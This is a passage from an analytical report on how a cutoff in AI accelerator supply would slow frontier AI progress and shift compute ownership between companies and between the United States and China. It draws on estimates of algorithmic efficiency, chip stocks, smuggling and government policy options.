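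Developers could also train for longer. Epoch AI found that frontier training runs have lengthened by 1.4 times a year since 2020, which accounts for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. It expects runs to stop lengthening around 2027, because runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense. One reason is that a company that starts later can use better chips and algorithms and still finish with a better model. If no better chips were coming, the limit might move beyond nine months. But if developers would reach the limit even without a cutoff, growth would slow anyway, and the cutoff would reduce growth by less than the trend suggests.

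### Does progress follow compute?

In 2024 there was a good case that AI capability depended on compute. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) drew on 75 experts and attributed recent advances mostly to developers using ever more resources. The experts disagreed about what would come next, with some expecting a slowdown and others extremely rapid progress. If capability depended on compute alone, a cutoff would stop progress once developers had used up their reserve of experiments and services. Each further year without chips would then delay progress by a year, so a slow rebuilding of Taiwan's fabs would delay it by several years.

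The evidence from 2026 points much more towards algorithms. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, credits them with most of the recent growth in capabilities. Some Claude models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations set new records, though Grok 4 had used about 5 × 10²⁶ a year earlier. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said many of the models were far below 10²⁶, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

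McCandlish's figure is for a single training run, so it leaves out the experiments that made the run so efficient. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A developer could therefore need a very large number of chips even if its final run is small.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a developer could reach the same capability a year later with about a sixth of the training compute. According to Epoch AI, the method combines many benchmarks to place models on one capability scale, then uses statistics to separate the gains that came with more training compute from those that came with better software. Its weakness is that it attributes anything the compute figures miss to software, and many developers no longer publish how much compute they use.

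If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year and training compute grows 2.6-fold, algorithms would account for about 65% of the growth in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. This fits the guess in *My picture of the present in AI* that algorithms provide 60–80% of progress.

Efficiency also seems to have contributed a lot to OpenAI's recent models. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the logarithm of OpenAI's perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The supply of new chips hasn't accelerated nearly as much, although OpenAI could have moved more of its compute into pretraining. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As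 Measure of Intelligence*, an employee of METR, which evaluates AI models and published that analysis, thinks efficiency is a very large part of the speed-up. Measured capabilities have accelerated much less than perplexity, and nobody has settled why.

Some capability gains come after pretraining. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining result but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Reinforcement learning can raise capability a great deal without a better base model, but these gains would still require accelerators after a cutoff.

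### Better algorithms need experiments

The main objection to the algorithmic view is that researchers need accelerators to test new algorithms. A cutoff would therefore slow algorithmic progress as well as growth in compute.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

pace of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

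By this formula, halving the compute for experiments would slow software progress by 27%. Research labour, human or AI, would have to grow about 1.8-fold to make up for it.

METR had estimated that AI caused 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli objects that a company whose researchers become, say, three times as productive has good reason to give them three times as much compute, so compute deserves part of the credit. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, reports that the 80% is then split 55 to 45 between AI and compute. This attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to compute, with 20% unexplained.

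The calculation assumes that extra compute costs the same however much a company already uses. By Barlark's account, the full 80% would be justified for AI only if the cost of extra compute rose about 2.5 times with every doubling of the amount used. That is unlikely in a normal year but might be about right after a cutoff, because every additional experiment would have to take chips from users, final training or another company. AI researchers would then have to work with the chips their employer already had, and the effect on AI development would depend heavily on how well they could do that.

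### Can research labour replace chips?

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for almost any shortage of compute. If it is below 1, they are complements, and progress hits a ceiling however many researchers there are. Greenblatt's formula is the case where it equals exactly 1. The general version is:

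pace = (0.55 × labour^ρ + 0.45 × compute^ρ)^(1 ÷ ρ), where the elasticity is 1 ÷ (1 − ρ)

The table shows how the pace of software progress changes when labour grows but compute for experiments doesn't. It uses the illustrative weights of 0.55 and 0.45 throughout.

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.8 times the pace | 35 times |
| 1 | 3.5 times | 13 times |
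| 0.5 | 2.0 times | 2.2 times |

Having a hundred times as many AI researchers would help a great deal in the top row, but in the bottom row it would help hardly more than having ten times as many.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their model, labour and compute came out as substitutes when they used total research compute, but as complements when they adjusted compute for the size of frontier models. They made this adjustment because an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one.

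Neither result deserves much weight, because the sample is small, with four companies over ten years, and nearly all the labour in it was human. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's merged code by May 2026, so estimates based on human labour may no longer apply.

*My picture of the present in AI* estimates that faster coding has sped up engineering by 1.6 times but overall AI progress by only 1.15 to 1.2 times, partly because experiments still need compute.

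AI labour also runs on accelerators. Emberson reports in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that the value of the coding agents OpenAI's researchers use has been doubling at about that rate. If this continued for a year, the value would grow about 4,000-fold. On a fixed stock of chips, agents and experiments would soon compete for the same machines, unless the agents came to need much less compute.

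With fixed compute, developers could also miss some good ideas. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that many algorithms help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. For example, a hypothetical method might improve efficiency by 1.1 times at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times at 10²⁵. If training runs stopped growing, developers would never get the larger gain from such methods. Davidson thinks the effect is probably small, because companies seem to measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and compute changes little in that time. The sixfold estimate may be more affected, because it comes from comparing models across years of rapid growth in compute.

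### Effective compute after a cutoff

Greenblatt's formula gives a rough estimate of how much algorithmic progress would slow. Suppose progress of sixfold a year depends on experimental compute quadrupling every year. If that compute stayed flat while labour stayed on its previous trend, the pace would fall to 54% of normal after one year and 29% after two, averaging 74% over the first year and 57% over the first two. These figures slightly overstate the slowdown, because a developer that progresses more slowly also uses up the easy ideas more slowly.

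Half pace is therefore a reasonable cautious case for a cutoff of about two years. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* offers another loose comparison. Among open-weight reasoning models whose base models predicted text equally well, capability rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% interval: 35–75%). But the developers of these models could still buy chips for reinforcement learning and experiments.

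The projection starts at 1 on the day of the cutoff, with attrition of 4% a year and an empty pipeline. Half pace means that efficiency grows by the square root of 6, about 2.4 times a year. After *t* years:

- Full pace: effective compute = (0.96 × 6)^*t*
- Half pace: effective compute = (0.96 × 2.4)^*t*

Without a cutoff, it would be (2.6 × 6)^*t*. The table gives each result and, in brackets, how much time it lags behind that trend.

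| Time since the cutoff | No cutoff | Algorithms at full pace | Algorithms at half pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.9 | 2.4 (2 months behind) | 1.5 (4 months) |
| 1 year | 16 | 5.8 (4 months) | 2.4 (8 months) |
| 2 years | 243 | 33 (9 months) | 5.5 (17 months) |
| 3 years | 3,800 | 190 (13 months) | 13 (25 months) |

Frontier AI would keep improving in both cases. One estimate of the recovery time after the destruction of Taiwan's fabs is 20 months, and losing all deliveries for that long would delay frontier AI by 7 to 14 months. For a developer whose own compute would have quadrupled every year, the delay after one year would be 5 to 9 months instead of 4 to 8. All of these delays would start three to six months later because of accelerators already sold but not yet running.

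Moving compute from experiments to final training would help for a while. Under the 10–40–50 split, moving half of the experiment compute would triple the compute for final runs, which is worth about five months of normal progress. It would also slow algorithmic progress by 27%, which would cancel the gain after a little over two years. A developer that expected new chips within a year should probably make the move, but one that expected to wait five years should keep the compute for experiments.

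The largest uncertainty is whether the sixfold rate would have continued. Effective compute also doesn't measure usefulness, since a model can become several times more efficient to train and still be too expensive to offer widely when accelerator rents have tripled.

### Published forecasts of delay

Few forecasts consider a loss of chips. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* criticises forecasters for leaving out a war that starts for reasons unrelated to AI. When the post appeared, the prediction market Manifold gave a 37% chance of an invasion of Taiwan before 2030 and a 22% chance of one by the end of 2027. The post describes the 22% figure as a bit high.

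Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) included war in their forecast, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They multiplied the probabilities of ten steps towards AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, and got a 0.4% chance of reaching it by 2043. One step was avoiding derailment by war, and they put the chance of derailment at 30% if the earlier steps had gone well. They argued that even without a wider war, sanctions after an invasion of Taiwan would stop most of the world's AI chip production. They estimated the delay from losing TSMC at a handful of years.

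A delay of that length would affect their forecast only if such AI would otherwise have arrived shortly before 2043. A 30% chance of derailment therefore requires either a very high chance of war or damage far beyond TSMC. A handful of years is also longer than the projection above suggests. A three-year delay would require deliveries to stop for more than four years if algorithmic progress continued at half pace, or more than eight years at full pace. Their estimate is easier to defend if algorithmic progress nearly stops without new chips, or if rebuilding takes a decade.

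The closest thing to a model of a compute shock comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) proposes that developers limit research aimed at more capable AI to 15% of their compute. Larsen and Dean, who wrote the paper, estimate that starting this cap in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI, by about a year. They call the estimate rough and are not very confident in the details.

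In the example of a company without a cap, such research takes 64% of compute, so the cap would cut it by a factor of about four. If a developer's compute would otherwise grow fourfold a year, a chip cutoff would take about a year to cause a reduction that large. The cap has its full effect at once, but research compute can grow again as the company buys more chips. It can't do so during a cutoff, so a cutoff lasting several years should cause a longer delay than the cap.

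Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's model to study a rule requiring developers to wait before using a new AI system for their own research. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delays build up because each new system arrives later and then contributes later to the next one. A cutoff would also delay AI systems that are better at research, but through a shortage of compute, so these numbers don't carry over directly.

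Anthropic's decision to delay its next pretraining run by six weeks differs from a supply shock because the company's other research continued, its accelerators were free for other work, and new ones kept arriving. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the AI Futures model puts the resulting delay in dangerous capabilities at a median of two to three days, which is probably a slight underestimate. If the whole world instead received no accelerators for six weeks and never made up the lost production, the projection above gives a delay of about two weeks if algorithmic progress continues at full pace and four weeks if it continues at half pace.

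## Ownership estimates: who would hold compute after a shock

A cutoff would delay some developers and countries more than others. At first, everyone would keep the accelerators they already had, so shares of the world's compute would stay the same. Later, shares would shift towards whoever controlled the factories that still worked. China has about a tenth of the world's compute and makes some chips itself, so this shift could favour it. But at its 2026 output, China would need more than a decade to overtake the United States, even if the United States got no new chips.

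### Owners and users

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. There is no newer estimate, and it is unclear whether the share has kept rising. Nvidia said customers outside this group led its growth in the quarter to January 2026, but Google's TPU shipments have also risen sharply.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns a quarter of the total, mostly in its own TPUs. The table combines this with Epoch AI's other ownership estimates, and its last row is the remainder of the roughly 20 million H100e sold by then.

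| Owner, end of 2025 | Million H100e | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 | 25% |
| Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 9 | 46% |
| Chinese companies, excluding smuggled chips | Just over 1 | 5% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4% |
| Chips smuggled into China | 0.66 | 3% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.55 | 3% |
| Everyone else | Just under 3 | 14% |

Nobody keeps a register of accelerators, so Epoch AI estimates who owns Nvidia's chips. It starts with Nvidia's statements that its largest four or five customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. It divides that half using analysts' estimates, such as 21% for Microsoft, and checks the results against each customer's capital spending. For example, an 11% share for Meta would have meant that Nvidia's part of Meta's spending fell in 2025, during an AI boom, so Epoch AI raised the share to about 13%. It also adds 3–6% to the big companies' chip counts because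 they pay 5–10% less per server than smaller clouds.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* defines ownership loosely. It assigns Colossus 2 to SpaceXAI, although outside investors own part of it, and assigns rented chips to the cloud company that rents them out. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore barely appear as owners, despite using 2.9 million H100e between them. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind used about 1.6 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. Together the five developers used 6.1 million, less than a third of all the compute sold.

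Owning compute rather than renting it would matter more after a cutoff. DeepMind used only about a third of Google's compute, and the rest ran search, advertising and Google's cloud business, so Google could give DeepMind more chips without buying any. OpenAI, which rents its compute, could get more only if a cloud company agreed to take chips from another customer or from its own products.

### How much compute does China have?

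Customs records offer a separate way to estimate each country's share of the stock, because nearly all advanced AI chips leave from packaging plants in Taiwan. The earlier figures of 72% for the United States and 10% for China come from this method. The American share of new compute reached 78% in the first half of 2026, according to yam News, a Taiwanese site. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are slow.

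Other estimates of China's share range from 5% to 14%, mainly because they include different chips.

| What the estimate includes | Million H100e, around the end of 2025 | Share of the world's 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Huawei chips (Epoch AI) | Just over 1 | 5% |
| The same, plus smuggled chips (Epoch AI) | 1.7 | 8–9% |
| All chips in China (ChinaTalk) | 1.8 | 9% |
| The same, plus chips rented abroad (ChinaTalk) | 2.8 | 14% |

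ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total at 2.8 million H100 equivalents (H100e), with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The total consists of 460,000 H100e of legal imports, 452,000 of smuggled chips, 904,000 of Chinese chips and just over a million of rented capacity. A second ChinaTalk analyst worked backwards from the needs of China's AI companies and also got 2.8 million. The analysts didn't compare results until they had finished, but the second estimate relies on a lot of guesswork, so the match may be luck.

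Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates smuggling in two ways. One starts with the chips that allegedly left legal channels and assumes that investigators detect about a quarter of the total. The other multiplies the number of sellers in China by their likely sales. The medians are 530,000 and 700,000 H100e, respectively, and the combined range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Smuggled chips can also make other countries' totals too high. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. If the other 50,000 went to China, a count based on Nvidia's sales would put them in the wrong country. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports a similar gap in customs records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded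 $0.6 billion of exports to China.

The total could be higher still. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If that figure means IT power, it would be 1.0–1.7 million H100e, depending on the mix of old and new chips. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in November because Beijing hadn't approved large-scale imports. Those chips equal nearly a fifth of China's estimated stock, and Beijing could release them with a single decision.

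Rented compute is the least certain part of these estimates. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100e. The upper end is close to the most the clouds could physically supply, so it is weak evidence of how much Chinese companies use. Much of this renting is legal. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes Chinese customers reserving capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years and a $1.2 billion deal that gives Tencent access to 15,000 B200s in Japan.

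In a crisis, the smuggled chips would stay in China, but the United States and its allies could cut off access to the rented ones. That would reduce the compute available to Chinese companies by 36% in a day, based on ChinaTalk's figures.

### When would two holders' shares cross?

Suppose country A has 100 units of compute and no new supply, while country B has 10 and makes 10 more every year. If no chips fail, B catches up after nine years.

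Attrition shortens the wait, because A has more chips to lose. Let *A* and *B* be the starting stocks, *q* B's yearly output and *d* the continuous attrition rate. The stocks are equal when B's surviving new chips match what is left of the original gap:

(*q* ÷ *d*) × (1 − exp(−*dt*)) = (*A* − *B*) × exp(−*dt*)

Solving for *t* gives:

*t* = ln(1 + *d* × (*A* − *B*) ÷ *q*) ÷ *d*

With 4% attrition a year, B catches up after 7.7 years instead of 9. Growth in B's output has a much larger effect. If output starts at 10 a year and doubles annually, B catches up in less than three years even with no attrition.

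The United States' 72% share of the mid-2026 stock is about 23.8 million H100e, and China's 10% share is about 3.3 million, a gap of 20.5 million. The table assumes the United States receives nothing.

| China's yearly output (million H100e) | Years to catch up, no attrition | Years to catch up, 4% attrition |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41 | 24 |
| 1 | 20 | 15 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| 15 | 1.4 | 1.3 |

Errors in estimates of chip smuggling hardly affect these results. If China had a million H100e more than estimated, the 15-year figure in the second row would fall by about six months, or by about a year if those chips had been wrongly counted as American.

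Shares would change slowly at first. If China made a million H100e a year and every country lost 4% of its chips a year, China's share of the world's compute would rise from 10% to 15% in two years, and the American share would fall from 72% to 68%. The American share might rise at first, as chips sold before the cutoff came online. Repairs could also favour the United States, since Nvidia doesn't service smuggled chips. If China lost 12% of its chips a year and the United States 4%, and neither made new ones, the American advantage would grow from 7 to 1 to 11 to 1 in five years.

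### What China can make

Which row applies depends mainly on Huawei, the largest Chinese designer of AI chips, and SMIC, the foundry that makes most of its new processors. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, or 880,000 H100e, and Nvidia to sell 23 million H100e. The Council on Foreign Relations also estimates Huawei's 2026 output at about 4% of Nvidia's, falling to 2% in 2027.

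Much of that output still uses foreign parts. A teardown of Huawei's 2025 flagship, the Ascend 910C, found processor dies from TSMC and HBM from South Korea. Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before the controls of December 2024, and Epoch AI expects them to run out in 2026. Huawei's new Ascend 950 relies far more on SMIC. Its two dies are about 400 square millimetres each, compared with 665 for those in the 910C, probably because too many of SMIC's large dies are defective.

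Memory is now the tightest limit. Of the 1.5 million chips, about 240,000 use Chinese HBM and 750,000 use slower memory that Chinese factories can also supply. Each of these chips is worth about half an H100, so China could have made roughly 0.5 million H100e in 2026 with its own memory, the amount in the first row of the table. A cutoff in Korea would hurt Huawei too, but less each year as Chinese memory production grows.

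CXMT, China's largest memory maker, plans to increase its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese HBM alone would then support about a million H100e a year. In a very optimistic case for 2030, in which China makes 2 million DRAM wafers a month and uses 30% of them for HBM, the figure rises to 12–18 million. If China followed that path after a mid-2026 cutoff and the United States still received nothing, China's stock of compute would overtake the US stock in the second half of 2030.

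Both conditions are doubtful. To expand that fast, China would need chipmaking tools it can't yet make, and a war would probably end sales and servicing of foreign tools. The H100e count also overstates how useful Huawei's chips are. DeepSeek tried to train a model on them and went back to Nvidia, even though Huawei had sent engineers to help.

American supply also probably wouldn't stay at zero for four years. The surviving factories outside China are nearly all in the United States or allied countries: TSMC's fab in Arizona, Samsung's foundries, the Korean memory plants and Micron's plant in Japan. The earlier estimate for Arizona was 12 million H100e a year once there were enough packaging lines. If American buyers bought all of that output from mid-2027, the United States would have about 49 million H100e at the start of 2030, compared with 9 million for China on its optimistic path.

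If those Arizona chips were Blackwells with 192 gigabytes of HBM each, they would need about a fifth of the HBM that the world wanted in 2026, which Korea could easily supply. If Korea were also cut off, Micron might come close to supplying enough, but some of its memory fabs are in Taiwan.

### Would the United States lose more?

The Council on Foreign Relations argues that the AI race has raised Taiwan's importance more for Washington than for Beijing. Even OpenAI's first in-house chip, Jalapeño, comes from TSMC, and labour and water shortages could prevent chip factories in Arizona from making much difference before the AI race is decided. China is already preparing to do without Taiwan's factories, and its regulators have considered barring companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from having advanced chips made at foreign foundries.

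Growth figures support this view. The United States was receiving 78% of deliveries in mid-2026, or about 24 million H100e a year, which was more than its entire stock at the time. A year after a complete cutoff, it would have 37% of the compute it would otherwise have had. China would have 43–47%, assuming its share would otherwise have stayed at 10% and it kept making 0.5–0.9 million H100e a year. American companies have also raised and borrowed far more money in expectation of growth.

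The opposing view is that the size of the stock matters more than lost growth. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argued that total compute would remain an American advantage even as Chinese models caught up. The AI Futures Project likewise thinks that "it all comes down to compute", and adds that TSMC depends on equipment from America and its allies. The United States would start with seven times as much compute as China. Its largest sites are also far bigger than China's. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has a capacity of about 100,000 H100e, or 7% of that of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

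Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to semiconductor supply shocks. That estimate covers chips throughout the economy, so it mostly concerns industries other than AI. But if China's car and electronics factories ran short of chips, the government might give AI fewer of SMIC's wafers.

The case for a continued American lead is stronger. The United States would fall further below its own plans, but China's likely output would not close a sevenfold gap within a few years. The main exception is a war in which China captures TSMC's fabs and keeps them running. If China produced half of the world's mid-2026 output, about 15 million H100e a year, it would catch up in 16 months, but it would struggle to keep the fabs running for the reasons given earlier.

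### Who would get compute within each country

Even if a country's share of compute stays fixed, compute can still move between companies within it. Long contracts and prepayments protect the largest customers only until they expire. Google or Microsoft could then raise the price, keep the chips for its own products or favour a developer it had invested in. If rents had tripled by then, a lab that relies on investors for funding might not be able to pay.

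Small companies and academic researchers would probably lose access sooner. Some universities own clusters, but these can be tiny by industry standards. The 848 GPUs in the Delta system in Illinois amount to fewer than 300 H100e. A researcher who needed 10,000 H100e would have to rent them or ask a large company to donate them.

Most countries are in a similar position. Nvidia earned 15% of its 2025 data-centre revenue from what it calls sovereign AI, projects meant to give countries outside the United States their own AI capacity. It named customers in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and Britain. Private companies own many of these projects, so a government would need a contract or a legal order to use them. Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand host large American-owned data centres and could in principle seize the buildings, but American companies would still control repairs and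 much of the software.

### What governments could do

The Defense Production Act lets the US president put military orders first and allocate scarce materials and services. After a cutoff, the government could use it to get new accelerators or cloud capacity before other buyers. If it reserved 10% of the compute in the United States, it would have about 2.4 million H100e, more than any single developer used at the end of 2025.

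History suggests that such orders can work but have limits. In 1942 the US government stopped production of civilian cars so the factories could make weapons. In 2020 President Trump used the Defense Production Act to order General Motors to make ventilators. But when President Truman seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War, the Supreme Court made him give them back. Buying time on a company's accelerators is therefore easier to defend in court than taking them without authority from Congress.

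Governments could also restrict exports. The AI Diffusion rule of January 2025 would have gone furthest. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes it as controlling who could import advanced chips, how many, and where they could use them. The rule would have capped many countries at roughly 50,000 H100s, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025). That is about 3% of Colossus 2's present capacity. The Trump administration withdrew the rule before the caps took effect, but governments could still use its design to ration chips.

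Companies may also stop exports before a law requires them to. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, and that Dell and Supermicro couldn't deliver servers that customers there had already ordered.

If few new chips were arriving, controlling remote access to compute would matter more than controlling chip exports. US-headquartered cloud companies have about 80% of the world's compute, so the US government could affect users almost everywhere by deciding which customers those companies may serve. It would first need to know who the users are, and cloud companies don't publish how much compute they rent to Chinese customers.

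Allies could instead agree to pool compute. After the 1973 oil embargo, importing countries created the International Energy Agency, whose members hold emergency stocks and have agreed to share oil in a severe shortage. Compute is easier to share than oil because nobody has to ship it. In 2020, American agencies, companies and universities pooled supercomputer time for COVID-19 research within weeks. But their machines were mostly publicly funded or donated, and the research used only a small part of their capacity. After a cutoff, a pool would have to take accelerators away from paying customers. Owners who expected this would have good reason to understate how many they had.
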